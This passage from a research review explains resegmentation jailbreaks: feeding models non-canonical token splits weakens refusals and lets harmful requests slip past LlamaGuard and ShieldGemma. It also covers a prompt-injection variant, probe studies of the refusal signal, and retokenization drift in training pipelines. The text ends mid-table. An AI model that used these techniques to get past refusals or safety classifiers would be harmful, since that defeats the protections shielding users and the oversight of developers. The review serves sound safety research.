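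Resegmenting also weakened refusals on two smaller sets of requests, but the size of the effect varied widely. On the 100 requests of the Malicious set, Llama 3's StrongREJECT score rose from 0.176 to 0.517, while Gemma 2's rose only from 0.042 to 0.104. GPT-4o mini rated 1.4% of Gemma 2's responses a 5, compared with 33.4% for AutoDAN.

Because resegmentation doesn't change the text, an attacker can combine it with attacks that do. Geh and colleagues inserted the segmentations they had already found into the prompts of the other three methods. On OLMo 2, this raised AutoDAN's AdvBench score from 0.239 to 0.670, the highest AdvBench score in the study. On Gemma 2, it slightly lowered AutoDAN's score, from 0.429 to 0.390. On Llama 3, every combination beat the text-changing attack alone but scored well below resegmentation alone.

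They suggest that Meta's safety training may have included known jailbreaks, so that Llama 3 recognizes the added text and refuses. Another possibility is that a segmentation found for the bare request works less well inside a longer prompt. Wolf and colleagues ran a new search for each combined prompt and saw a similar pattern, which favours the first explanation. With Llama-3.2-3B, the search succeeded on 25% of requests with a jailbreak template and 32% without one. With OLMo-2-7B, it succeeded on 68% with a template and 40% without. These comparisons are only rough if the tests with and without a template used different requests.

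### Safety classifiers

Many services supplement refusals with a safety classifier, a separate model that labels requests or responses as safe or unsafe. Geh and colleagues tested two, LlamaGuard and ShieldGemma. These have the same tokenizers as Llama 3 and Gemma 2 respectively, so the researchers could reuse the segmentations they had already found against the chat models. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each classifier labelled safe.

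| Request set | LlamaGuard, canonical | LlamaGuard, resegmented | ShieldGemma, canonical | ShieldGemma, resegmented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 3.27% | 16.15% | 53.27% | 63.27% |
| Malicious | 9.00% | 16.00% | 79.00% | 86.00% |
| Masterkey | 33.33% | 55.56% | 80.00% | 86.67% |

On AdvBench, LlamaGuard missed about five times as many requests after resegmentation. On Masterkey, it missed 25 requests instead of 15, but that set has only 45 requests. ShieldGemma missed more than half of the harmful requests even in canonical tokens, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of resegmentation.

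Geh and colleagues also applied the attacks to 100 harmless questions to measure the classifiers' false alarm rates. LlamaGuard flagged 2% in canonical tokens, 3% after resegmentation, 57% with a GCG string attached, and 95% inside an FFA template. LlamaGuard apparently treats the text added by familiar jailbreaks as a warning sign even when the question is harmless, whereas resegmentation adds no text.

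The search targeted only the chat model's compliance, so an attacker who also searched for ways around the LlamaGuard classifier might get more requests past it. However, the reported figures count every request the classifier missed, whether or not the chat model then gave a harmful answer.

The attack on a classifier also depends on whether developers pass the classifier the attacker's token IDs or plain text. If it receives text, its tokenizer will encode the request canonically and this attack will fail. A classifier whose vocabulary differs from the chat model's has to work from text anyway.

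### Prompt injection

In a prompt injection, an attacker slips instructions into material that a model processes for someone else. Geh and colleagues tested a version in which a user sends a harmless request, such as a question about apple pie, in canonical tokens. The attacker can't alter the request but can append an instruction to ignore it and print an offensive phrase. The researchers compared canonical and adversarial segmentations of that instruction.

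The experiment combined 11 user requests, 8 versions of the instruction and 5 offensive phrases into 440 cases, with 64 responses generated for each. A response counted as a success if it contained the offensive phrase and no words from a list of those typical of refusals. The adversarial segmentations consistently succeeded more often than the canonical ones in all three models.

The 440 test cases are less varied than they might appear, because one user request is listed twice and the eight instructions are the same sentence with different capitalization and separators. The scoring is also rough, because the models often censored or misspelled the offensive words, and an exact match for the phrase misses those responses.

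To use a chosen segmentation, this attacker would also have to insert token IDs into another person's prompt after tokenization, which requires unusual access. Ordinary prompt injections hide in web pages, e-mails and documents, which arrive as text, so the tokenizer converts them to canonical tokens.

### Random segmentations and searched ones

Geh and colleagues' tests of refusal don't show how much the search contributes, because it starts from a random segmentation that may already weaken refusals. Wolf and colleagues measured this on the instruction-tuned OLMo-2-7B with 200 AdvBench requests. The model always chose its most likely next token, and a classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses.

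With canonical tokens, the model gave no unsafe responses. It gave unsafe responses on 22.8% of attempts with random segmentations that added 21 to 40 tokens, and on 40.0% with segmentations from the search. Random segmentation therefore achieved more than half the search's success rate.

Without access to probabilities, an attacker could make up for some of the difference between random segmentation and the search by making more attempts, provided they can recognize a useful answer. If attempts were independent, two random segmentations would produce at least one unsafe response about 40% of the time, the same rate as the search. Attempts probably aren't independent, because some requests are easier to get past the model than others, so repeated attempts would help less than this calculation suggests.

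It's hard to predict which requests will succeed. Wolf and colleagues checked whether the attack works better on requests that the model only narrowly refuses in canonical tokens. The strength of the canonical refusal predicted the outcome no better than a coin toss. The model's general sensitivity to splits in the request did only a little better. So a developer can't find the vulnerable requests by looking for weak refusals under normal conditions. (These predictions come from an earlier round of attacks, which Wolf and colleagues later corrected for other results but not for this one.)

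### The refusal signal inside the model

To see what changes inside OLMo-2-7B, Wolf and colleagues trained two probes on its hidden states at the last token before it replies to canonical prompts. The refusal probe distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. The topic probe sorts harmful requests into six groups, such as malware, fraud and weapons. They then applied the probes, without retraining, to 63 other harmful requests in three segmentations. The random segmentations had the same depth as the ones the search found for each request.

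| Segmentation | Refusal probe: labelled harmful | Topic probe: correct topic |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canonical | 100% | 76.2% |
| Random, same depth | 60.3% | 57.1% |
| Found by search | 31.7% | 58.7% |

The topic probe still works reasonably well on attacked requests, given that always guessing the most common topic would be right 35% of the time. The search did no more damage to it than random segmentation of the same depth, and the two results differ by a single request. But the search cut the refusal probe's accuracy by almost another half. After the search, the refusal probe labelled more than two thirds of the harmful requests as harmless.

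The table also shows that random segmentation harms both refusal and topic information. Depth alone accounts for most of the refusal probe's loss and all of the topic probe's. The contrast between intact comprehension and missing refusal is therefore a matter of degree, and it is clearest when an attacker searches for a segmentation that produces it.

This selectivity arises because the search rewards the start of a relevant, compliant answer. The model must still understand the request to produce one, so segmentations that destroy the request's meaning score badly. Wolf and colleagues confirmed this with a search that targeted the topic probe instead. That search made the topic probe fail on 36 of the 49 requests it had classified correctly in canonical tokens, while the refusal probe still labelled about 90% of all 63 requests as harmful. Each search therefore mainly damages what it targets,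 and topic information is not inherently sturdier than the refusal signal. These numbers, too, come from the earlier round of attacks.

To test whether the model uses the refusal signal, Wolf and colleagues tried to restore it. They took the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless canonical prompts, in a layer halfway through the model. This "refusal direction" is a fixed list of numbers that they could add to the hidden states while the model wrote its reply. The method comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that a single such direction controls refusal in many chat models.

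Wolf and colleagues tested the effect of adding the refusal direction on the 80 attacked requests that had produced unsafe responses. With it, the model refused 78.7% of the requests, and the share of unsafe responses fell from 100% to 5%. The remaining responses were neither refusals nor unsafe. When they instead added a random direction of the same size, the model refused none of the requests, and 92.5% of the responses were still unsafe. They conclude that the attack leaves the model's refusal mechanism intact but fails to trigger it.

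That conclusion seems right but incomplete. The experiment shows that the model can still refuse these requests, but it doesn't rule out other causes of the failure. In a control test, the refusal direction also made the model refuse 55% of harmless prompts. An intervention that strong might restore refusals even if the attack had done other damage as well.

It is also unclear whether the attack suppresses the model's recognition of harm or only its refusal. Wolf and colleagues trained the refusal probe to separate harmful from harmless prompts. OLMo-2-7B refuses nearly all the harmful ones in canonical tokens, so a probe trained on these prompts can't distinguish recognition of harm from refusal. The researchers interpret its output as refusal because Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that models encode the two separately, with refusal at the prompt position this probe reads. If so, an attacked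 model might still recognize a request as harmful and answer it anyway. Testing this would require a harmfulness probe at a different position.

Resegmenting a request may remove the refusal signal or only change its form. Wolf and colleagues argue that it removes the signal, because a newly fitted probe did no better on attacked requests than the original. For the unmodified OLMo-2-7B, however, both probes were trained on the same model's canonical prompts, so we would expect them to agree. A stronger test would train a new probe on resegmented harmful and harmless requests and check whether it could still tell them apart.

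### Why comprehension outlasts refusal

Geh and colleagues explain the attack by the difference in scale between pretraining and safety training. In pretraining, a model reads enough text to connect a word's meaning with many of its fragments and spellings. Safety training then uses comparatively little data, perhaps too little for refusals to extend to the same range of inputs. Wolf and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization", a term from Wei and colleagues (2023) for cases where a model's abilities carry over to unusual inputs but its safety training doesn't.

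If this explanation is right, other unusual inputs should weaken refusals too, even when they are tokenized canonically. Wolf and colleagues tested this by replacing eight random characters in each of the 200 harmful requests. The share of unsafe responses from OLMo-2-7B rose from zero to 19.5%, not far below the 22.8% for random segmentations. The result supports the explanation and fits Zheng and colleagues' proposal that models treat split words much like misspelled ones. It also means an attacker who can send only text can get a similar effect from typos, although a filter or a human reader could notice them.

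The explanation also predicts that a model should refuse resegmented requests if its safety training includes them. Wolf and colleagues found that fine-tuning on resegmented prompts restored most refusals when the prompts included harmful requests, but helped only a little when all of them were harmless, so practice at reading unusual segmentations was not enough. The result also counts against Geh and colleagues' suggestion that a full solution might require building safety into pretraining, because a short round of fine-tuning restored most refusals in the small models that Wolf and colleagues tested.

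The difference in scale can't be the whole explanation, however, because instruction tuning also uses much less data than pretraining, yet some of its effects carry over to resegmented text. Zheng and colleagues found that base models often respond with garbled words to text split into single characters, while instruction-tuned models respond fluently. Models learn both fluent answering and refusal from canonical prompts after pretraining, but resegmentation weakens refusal more.

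One possible reason is that refusal, unlike fluency, is meant for only some prompts. The model must first recognize a request as one it should refuse, and an unusual segmentation can interfere with this recognition. Another possible reason is that safety training mostly affects the first few tokens a model writes, as Qi and colleagues (2025) found in work cited by Wolf and colleagues. A segmentation that changes how the reply begins might then change the rest of it. Nobody has directly compared these explanations for resegmented requests.

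### Judges, code errors and other models

The success rates depend heavily on how harmfulness is judged. Wolf and colleagues repeated their main comparison with a second classifier, from the HarmBench project, and it gave a lower rate in every case. One of the researchers also labelled by hand 56 responses that Llama Guard had judged unsafe. Only 39 of these (70%) helped with the harmful request, while nine were off topic, seven were refusals and one was nonsense. If the same proportion held for the final results, the rates for OLMo-2-7B would be about 16% instead of 22.8% for random segmentations, and 28% instead of 40.0% for the search. This correction is rough because the labelled responses came from the earlier round of attacks, but it leaves a clear effect in both cases.

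Wolf and colleagues used the published attack code from Geh and colleagues and later found two errors in the part that handles OLMo models. The code omitted a newline from the chat format during the search, and it generated responses without the marker that opens the assistant's turn. After they fixed both errors, the search's success rate on OLMo-2-7B dropped from 56.5% to 40.0%. If Geh and colleagues ran the same code, their OLMo 2 results may also be too high. Their Llama 3 and Gemma 2 results don't depend on that part of the code.

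Such errors can also make attacks look weaker than they are. In *AdversariaLLM*, fixing mistakes in tokenization and chat formatting raised the success rates of other attacks by up to 28% on some models. Small differences between papers' results may therefore reflect formatting more than the models.

Wolf and colleagues probed the hidden states of OLMo-2-7B only, but they ran the attack on two other models. The table compares their attack with BEAST, which adds a string of tokens to the request.

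| Model | Canonical | Resegmented by search | BEAST |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.0% | 32.0% | 41.0% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.0% | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.0% | 40.0% | 65.5% |

BEAST did better on all three models, though the comparison is inexact because the two attacks had different search budgets. Resegmentation is not the most effective known way to get past refusals in small models. Its main advantage for an attacker is that the request looks ordinary to anyone who reads only the text.

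The largest model in any of these refusal tests has 7 billion parameters, and the newest, Gemma 3, dates from 2025. Zheng and colleagues found that stronger models generally cope better with unfamiliar segmentations, but this doesn't show whether larger models would refuse more often. A stronger model might understand more resegmented requests well enough to give a harmful answer, or it might recognize more of them as requests it should refuse. Outside researchers can't easily test this on the leading commercial models, because most accept only text. The companies that run those models could test it, since they have access to the token IDs.

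## How often models write non-canonical tokens

Resegmentation attacks need someone who can feed a model unusual token IDs, but models also write non-canonical sequences on their own. A model generates its output one token at a time, and standard software doesn't check whether the tokenizer would have split the finished text the same way.

### Why a perfect model never would

Canonical tokens carry information about the text that follows them. In the toy vocabulary from the first section, the tokenizer turns every "the" into a single token, so the token "th" appears only where the next letter is not e, as at the end of "moth". A model that had learned this perfectly would give "e" and "en" zero probability after "th" and could never write [th, e] or [th, en].

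Wolf and colleagues prove the general result. For each training text, the model's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the canonical sequence. That probability equals the total probability of the text, over all its segmentations, multiplied by the share of this total that belongs to the canonical one. The loss therefore has two parts:

loss = −log P(text) − log(canonical share).

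The first part depends only on how well the model predicts the text. The second is zero if the canonical sequence has all of the text's probability, and positive otherwise. A model reaches the lowest possible loss only if it gives every other segmentation zero probability.

By the same formula, a model that already puts nearly all its probability on the canonical sequence gains little from moving the rest there. Geh and colleagues found that all the non-canonical segmentations of the word "Tokens" together had about 0.4% of the probability. Moving this to the canonical sequence would lower the loss on that word by only 0.004 nats.

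### Why real models sometimes do

Models learn from a finite amount of text, so their probabilities never match the ideal ones exactly. *Tokenization Multiplicity Leads to Arbitrary Price Variation in LLM-as-a-service* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason a model can write sequences it never saw in training. No token's probability is exactly zero, so there is some chance of a non-canonical token at every point.

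One unlikely token can then make a model likely to continue with a non-canonical sequence. Suppose a model trained on the toy vocabulary happens to start a word with the token "th". No word in its training text starts with that token, so the model has to generalize. If it has learned how words are spelled, as the experiments on split words suggest, it may well write "e" next.

Once an output becomes non-canonical, it stays that way. Chatzi and colleagues prove this for BPE and for the two other common types of tokenizer, Unigram and WordPiece. The argument for BPE is easiest to follow backwards. If a whole sequence is canonical, no merge crossed any boundary between its tokens, so the tokenizer would have split the opening part in the same way on its own. A canonical text therefore can't have a non-canonical beginning. (Most tokenizers first divide a text into chunks such as words, and the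 proof needs this step to behave regularly. There are a few exceptions involving spaces and English contractions.)

One word split in a non-canonical way makes a whole page non-canonical, even if every other token is canonical. The share of non-canonical outputs can therefore be far higher than the share of non-canonical tokens.

### From tokens to whole outputs

Suppose each token has the same chance p of making the output non-canonical, independently of the others. After n tokens, the share of non-canonical outputs is

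1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each token has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of being non-canonical, about 2% of 200-token outputs, 9.5% of 1,000-token outputs, and 63% of 10,000-token outputs will contain at least one non-canonical token.

In practice the errors aren't independent. Chatzi and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini translate longer Wikipedia texts into German and looked at words whose first occurrence was non-canonical. In 88% of these cases, every later occurrence of the word had the same non-canonical tokens. In 10%, every later occurrence was canonical, and the remaining 2% were mixed. The model apparently copies its earlier choice. Non-canonical tokens therefore cluster, and a given share of them affects fewer outputs than the formula predicts.

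In a 2024 paper, Geh and colleagues had Gemma, Llama 2 and Mamba generate texts of up to 128 tokens without a prompt and measured the percentage that were still canonical at different lengths. The percentage fell as the texts grew longer. Non-canonical tokens were especially common in text other than English, such as code and unusual Unicode characters. Unprompted text can be on any subject or in any language, so non-canonical tokens may be less common in ordinary use. In a later informal test by other researchers, prompted outputs stayed canonical for longer, and non-canonical ones appeared from about 512 tokens.

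### An audit of 24,576 outputs

Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, measured how often a training program that stores only text would train a model on tokens the model hadn't written. They generated 2,048 outputs from each of four models in each of three settings: three-digit addition, GSM8K (a set of grade-school maths problems) with the chat format, and GSM8K without it. They then decoded the outputs and encoded the text again. The table shows how many outputs changed.

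| Setting | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition | 7 (0.34%) | 0 | 1 (0.05%) | 4 (0.20%) |
| GSM8K | 5 (0.24%) | 1 (0.05%) | 8 (0.39%) | 83 (4.05%) |
| GSM8K, chat format | 1 (0.05%) | 0 | 3 (0.15%) | 106 (5.18%) |

The smallest model produced 189 of the 219 changed outputs on GSM8K alone. In every setting, at most 0.08% of the tokens the model wrote differed.

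The errors cluster within outputs. If 0.08% of tokens differed independently, about 15% of 200-token outputs would be affected, but the highest rate in the audit was 5.2%. One reason is that an affected output contained 2.6 differing tokens on average. Dividing 0.08% by 2.6 gives about one cluster per 3,250 tokens, which would affect 6% of 200-token outputs. Some outputs were shorter than the 200-token limit, which could account for the small remaining difference.

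Dong and Qin found 274 separate places where a model's tokens differed from the tokenizer's canonical ones. The model used more tokens than the tokenizer in 201 of them and fewer in 8. In the other 65, the number of tokens was the same but a boundary had moved, as when the model wrote [H, AVING] and the tokenizer returned [HAV, ING]. Most of the affected outputs came from Qwen2.5-0.5B, so other models might have a different mix.

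The low rates for addition are partly due to the task. The answers were at most 24 tokens long, and Qwen2.5 has a separate token for each digit, so it can tokenize a number in only one way. Llama 3.1 can put up to three digits in a token, so it can tokenize the same number in several ways. This may be why it had slightly more non-canonical outputs on addition than on the much longer maths answers, although the counts are too small to be sure.

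A sequence can also become non-canonical without the model choosing an unusual token, such as when a program joins the model's text to text from a tool like a calculator. Dong and Qin simulated this with GSM8K's reference solutions, in which annotations mark where a calculator's result belongs. At 19 of 8,564 boundaries, encoding the whole text at once gave different tokens from encoding the pieces separately. In all 19 cases, the tokenizer merged the equals sign at the end of the model's text with a decimal point or minus sign at the start of the result.

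### Differences between languages

The audit used English prompts. Chatzi and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B in several languages and found much higher rates outside English. They used short Wikipedia passages for three tasks, which were translating English texts, correcting typos and rephrasing sentences. They also asked the models to solve maths problems from MGSM, a multilingual version of GSM8K. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of whole outputs that were non-canonical, for Llama first and then for Qwen.

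| Output language | Translation | Correcting typos | Rephrasing | Maths problems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | – | 5.5 / 8.6 | 0.2 / 0.7 | 4.2 / 0.7 |
| Portuguese | 3.9 / 10.0 | 11.9 / 16.8 | 2.2 / 3.0 | – |
| French | 3.5 / 8.6 | 11.8 / 18.4 | 2.2 / 3.7 | 13.0 / 0.6 |
| German | 6.1 / 17.6 | 10.4 / 19.0 | 5.7 / 4.9 | 22.3 / 29.4 |
| Swahili | 18.6 / 37.2 | 17.4 / 19.4 | 10.3 / 18.0 | 32.7 / 42.5 |
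| Turkish | 27.6 / 44.4 | 26.8 / 33.4 | 17.0 / 17.0 | – |

Turkish and Swahili have the highest rates in every column where they appear. Training data contains much less text in these languages than in English, so models have fewer examples of the canonical tokens to learn from. Turkish and Swahili words also tend to need more tokens, which gives a model more chances to depart from the canonical sequence.

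The rate also depends on the task. In English, it was far higher for both models when they corrected typos than when they rephrased. The canonical tokenization of a misspelled word usually splits it into unusual fragments. A model that copies the first fragments and then corrects the rest would spell the word correctly but in non-canonical tokens. Chatzi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

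The table leaves out languages that don't use the Latin alphabet because, in most other scripts, a token often holds no more than one character, so many texts have only one possible segmentation. The table's rates therefore shouldn't be applied to these languages.

The rates also depend on how the experimenter samples the output. On English maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a non-canonical rate of 4.2% in the study by Chatzi and colleagues but only 0.05% to 0.24% in the audit by Dong and Qin. Chatzi and colleagues sampled from all tokens and asked the model to reason step by step. Dong and Qin stopped every answer at 200 tokens and used top-p sampling, which in their setup chose each token from only the most likely ones that together made up 95% of the probability. Longer answers and a wider choice of tokens would both raise the rate, but the two studies don't show how much each contributed.

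Top-p sampling doesn't remove all non-canonical outputs. The ones in the audit were sampled with top-p, so they didn't come only from the tiny probability that a model gives to every token. For rare strings such as "tongueless", where Gemma gives a non-canonical segmentation a higher probability than the canonical one, even always picking the most likely token could produce a non-canonical output.

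### Commercial models

Outsiders can sometimes detect non-canonical output even if a company doesn't reveal the token IDs, because companies charge by the token and report how many the model wrote. If a model returns the same text twice with different token counts, at least one of the sequences is non-canonical.

Chatzi and colleagues sent each prompt 100 times to three OpenAI models (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 mini), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. In German, every model except Gemini produced the same text with different token counts in at least one task. Fewer than 1% of Gemini's outputs had a token count that showed them to be non-canonical. In Turkish and Swahili, GPT-5 mini produced the same text with different token counts for at least 7% of prompts. The share of individual outputs affected could be much lower, because each prompt was tried 100 times.

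Counting tokens also misses outputs where the model moved a token boundary without changing the number of tokens. Such moves made up about a quarter of the differences in Dong and Qin's audit, so the true rates for these commercial models are probably somewhat higher than the counts show.

### Asking for separate tokens

The wording of a prompt alone can also get a model to write non-canonical tokens. One experimenter, who posted informal results online in 2026, asked Llama-3.2-1B to write two given words in order with nothing between them. For "key" and "board", the model wrote the tokens [key, board], although the tokenizer has a single token for "keyboard".

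The experimenter counted only the outputs in which the model produced the correct word. For eight words, all of these outputs were non-canonical: "keyboard" (8 outputs), "lighthouse" and "overflow" (6 each), "upload" and "everyone" (4 each), "background" and "outside" (3 each), and "something" (1). The model used the canonical token in 1 of 3 correct outputs for "download" and 2 of 3 for "inside".

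In total, 38 of the 41 correct outputs were non-canonical. The samples are tiny, and several other prompts didn't work. The effect is easy to explain, though, because the prompt contains "key" and "board" as separate tokens, and a model that copies them in order writes [key, board] without any knowledge of tokenization. The experimenter suspects that models would do this by default and that training teaches them to use the single token instead.

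Unlike the attacks in the previous section, this works for anyone who can type a prompt. But it produces only one kind of non-canonical output, so it doesn't show that a model can choose freely among many segmentations.

### Whether larger models do it less

The same experimenter measured how often several models write non-canonical tokens without being asked to. The rate was between 0% and 5% of tokens, depending on the context, and close to 0% for English prompts. The 5% figure is about 60 times the highest token rate in Dong and Qin's audit, but that audit covered only English.

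In these tests, larger models wrote non-canonical tokens less often. The trend was strong within model families and weaker between them. Other researchers in the same online discussion saw no such trend in their own tests, which they ran with and without prompts on models including a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

The experimenter measured the rate of incidents per token, while the other researchers measured the share of whole outputs that were non-canonical. Suppose a small model has one incident per 1,000 tokens and writes 100 tokens per output, and a large model has one per 5,000 tokens and writes 500 per output. By the formula above, about 9.5% of outputs are non-canonical for both models, even though the large model's rate per token is one-fifth of the small model's.

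Length can't explain the whole disagreement if the researchers compared outputs of equal length. In that case, both findings could still be true if larger models write non-canonical tokens in just as many outputs, but write fewer of them in each. The two sides may also have tested different models and prompts.

Dong and Qin's audit offers some evidence that the trend also holds for whole outputs, although they don't discuss it. Across the three settings, Qwen3-1.7B wrote 12 non-canonical outputs out of 6,144, and Qwen3-8B wrote one. The two models are from the same family and had the same length limits. The rate was also lower for the larger Qwen2.5 model. On English maths problems, the 0.5B model had a rate of 4% to 5%, while the 7B model had a rate of 0.7% in the study by Chatzi and colleagues, even though their sampling method should produce more non-canonical outputs. This evidence covers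 only English maths and two models in each family.

Size may matter mainly because larger models usually predict text better. The experimenter suggested that non-canonical tokens appear where a model is generally worse at writing, and a researcher on the other side agreed that small models seem to have learned the canonical sequences less completely. This explanation would also fit the high rates in Turkish and Swahili. If it is correct, a large model could still have a noticeable rate in a language or subject it knows poorly.

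### Long reasoning and further training

None of these tests measured the long chains of thought that current reasoning models write before answering. Dong and Qin tested two Qwen3 models, which can reason at length, but cut their outputs off at 200 tokens. Chatzi and colleagues ran GPT-5 mini with as little reasoning as possible and subtracted the hidden reasoning tokens from its token count.

Longer outputs could be more likely to contain a non-canonical sequence, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning, and each 200-token stretch is as likely to contain a non-canonical sequence as a GSM8K answer in the audit. With both prompt formats combined, about 91% of such texts would be non-canonical for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 13% for Qwen3-1.7B and 1% for Qwen3-8B. The Qwen3-8B figure is based on a single non-canonical answer out of 4,096, so it could easily be several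 times too high or too low.

Developers also usually train reasoning models by reinforcement learning, which could change how often they write non-canonical tokens. The model generates answers, and the training program rewards the good ones. Wolf and colleagues note that a standard model can encounter non-canonical tokens only during this kind of training, on its own outputs. If the program keeps the token IDs and an answer earns a reward, the model becomes more likely to write the same tokens again, including any non-canonical ones. But reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's outputs less varied, which should make rare tokens rarer.

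Deliberate training can raise the rate of non-canonical tokens. *FragToken* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four ordinary chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Before fine-tuning, their answers averaged 1.00 times the canonical number of tokens. After fine-tuning on fragmented answers, they averaged 1.99 to 2.46 times, depending on the model.

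## Where token identities are kept, lost or misreported

A model generates each token of a reply from the exact tokens it has already written, so the program running the model keeps the token IDs at least until the reply is finished. Most systems then pass on only the text, and the record of how the model split it into tokens is lost.

### From the model to its readers

Customers of a hosted model usually receive the decoded text and a count of the tokens they pay for. The example reply in OpenAI's chat reference, from GPT-6.2 Astra, contains the message and token counts but no token IDs. The reference also describes an optional list of log-probabilities with the text and bytes of each token. This list shows the token boundaries, but not every model offers it. Chatzi and colleagues received only the text and the token count from the interfaces for GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude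 3 Haiku.

Customers may see even less of a model's reasoning. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 return a short summary, but OpenAI charges for every hidden reasoning token.

When a conversation continues, the customer's application usually sends the earlier messages back as text. According to *No Token Left Behind*, a post by the open-source AI software group LMSYS, many serving programs then apply the chat template and the tokenizer again on every call. The chat template joins the messages into one text and marks who wrote each. A model that wrote "then" as [th, en] in its first reply therefore reads it as [then] when writing the second. The default templates for Qwen3 and Kimi K2 also drop any reasoning that the model wrote before the latest user message.

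The table shows what each party usually gets.

| Party | What it usually gets |
| --- | --- |
| The model, within one reply | The exact token IDs it has written so far |
| The serving program | The exact token IDs and their probabilities |
| A customer of a hosted model | Text and a token count, sometimes the text of each token |
| The same model, in a later turn | The canonical tokens of its earlier text |
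| A different model | The canonical tokens of its own tokenizer |
| A person reading a saved transcript | Text |
| A training program | The exact token IDs or the canonical ones, depending on its design |

A long chain of thought is usually part of a single reply, so the model has access to its own segmentation until it has answered. The company that runs the model could record the token IDs at any point, but outsiders mostly can't recover them.

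### Retokenization drift

A reinforcement learning program that has only the text of a model's answers must tokenize that text again, and it may then adjust the probabilities of tokens the model never chose. vLLM's October 2025 post *No More Retokenization Drift* names this mismatch "retokenization drift".

The problem grew when people began training agents, models that use tools over many turns. For single answers, trainers could get the token IDs directly from the serving program. An agent works through another program, called a harness, which runs the tools and assembles each new prompt. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that harnesses usually exchange text with the model, while the trainer works on tokens.

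The vLLM post lists two more causes of drift. A harness may turn a tool call into structured data and write it out again with different spacing, or the trainer and the serving program may use different chat templates. Both usually change the text as well as the tokens, so they aren't strictly resegmentation. Dong and Qin constructed nine cases of rewritten tool calls, and the text changed in all nine. They also reapplied a chat template in six cases. The text changed in four, and both the text and the tokens stayed the same in the other two.

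*AT²PO* (2026) compares training on stored token IDs with training on re-encoded text, using Qwen3-4B and questions that require several searches. It attributes an instability in training mainly to retokenization drift and reports that keeping the IDs removed this cause. But an agent's text also passes through tool parsing between turns, so the comparison may include changes to the text itself, which makes it hard to tell how much harm resegmentation does alone.

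### Pipelines that keep the token IDs

Developers have responded by passing the original token IDs from the serving program to the trainer. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return the IDs of the prompt and the reply alongside the text, so a harness can keep working with text while the trainer records the IDs.

Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026), a post on the company's site, recommends never re-encoding text that was decoded from tokens. The training program stores the whole conversation as one growing list of token IDs. It decodes each reply to check for a tool call, then discards the text. When the tool returns a result, the program encodes only the new message and appends its tokens to the list. If the model wrote "hello" as [he, llo], those two tokens stay in the list, and the trainer computes the update from them.

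The program encodes only the new message by rendering a dummy conversation with and without a tool result and keeping the difference. This works if adding a tool result leaves the earlier tokens unchanged. Hugging Face found that the templates of 18 of 19 model families met this condition, and that Qwen3's met it after a one-line change.

LMSYS calls this approach "token-in, token-out". It requires all the tokens of a turn's prompt and reply to appear unchanged at the start of the next turn's prompt. This keeps the update correct and also saves computation. A programming task may take 30 to 50 turns, and if each continues the last exactly, the trainer can process the whole task as one sequence instead of reprocessing the shared beginning for every turn.

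Several training systems now work this way. *ProRL Agent* (2026) describes a system that sends token IDs directly to the model and keeps the original IDs of the model's earlier replies in later prompts. In *Polar* (2026), the trainer copies the model's own tokens from the serving program, takes all others from the canonical encoding of the prompt, and trains only on the model's tokens. The server in *Miles v0.1* (2026) stores the IDs itself and overrides any token fields that an agent supplies, so the agent can't use those fields to replace the stored IDs with its own.

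Restoring the original token IDs can create a new mismatch. Suppose a model writes [th, en] in its first turn, the harness returns the text, and the model reads it as [then] before writing its second turn. If the training program later replaces [then] with [th, en], it has the right tokens for the first turn but evaluates the second turn after a prompt the model never read. He et al. raise this objection to two frameworks, AReaL and verl Uni-Agent, that substitute stored tokens when the text matches. The objection applies only if the model read the canonical version, so a system that restores the IDs before the model reads the prompt, as *ProRL Agent* describes, avoids the problem.

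The system built by He and colleagues joins two turns only if their tokens already match, and otherwise starts a new training sequence. In their coding experiments, 36% of the agent's attempts stayed in a single sequence. Retokenization caused some of the splits, but others occurred because the harness summarized earlier work or started additional agents.

Summarization limits every system of this kind. When a conversation nears the model's maximum length, long-running coding agents replace old turns with a short summary, which removes the original text and its tokens from the prompt. Hugging Face suggests training only on what the model writes after the last such replacement.

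These systems keep unusual segmentations but don't check for them. After each run, Miles compares its stored tokens with a fresh encoding of the conversation. Between message markers, it compares only the decoded text, so a reply in non-canonical tokens passes. LMSYS designed the check this way because it considers such differences harmless. They don't make the update incorrect, since the stored IDs are the ones the model generated. But the check wouldn't detect a model that began to choose its segmentations in an unusual way.

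### How far a new segmentation moves an update

Dong and Qin measured how sensitive a training update is to segmentation. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B solve three-digit additions and computed two updates from the same starting point on the same batch of eight answers. For the first update, they used the tokens the model had written, which were nearly all canonical. For the second, they split some of these tokens in two, leaving the text and rewards unchanged.

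An update is a long list of small changes to the model's parameters, so the difference between two updates has a length. Dong and Qin divided this by the average length of the updates themselves:

c = ‖Δ₁ − Δ₂‖ / average of ‖Δ₁‖ and ‖Δ₂‖.

They then needed something to compare c with, so they also computed an update on a different batch of answers. Their main result is the ratio

R = (average c after splitting tokens) / (average c after changing the batch).

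An R of 1 means that resegmenting the answers moves the update as far as replacing them with other answers. When Dong and Qin split one random token per answer, about one token in 25, R was 0.556. Replacing the answers turned the update by about 72 degrees on average, so for updates of equal length, an R of 0.556 corresponds to a turn of roughly 38 degrees.

The ratio rose with the share of tokens split in all four models.

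| Model | R, 3% split | R, 10% split | R, about a third split |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
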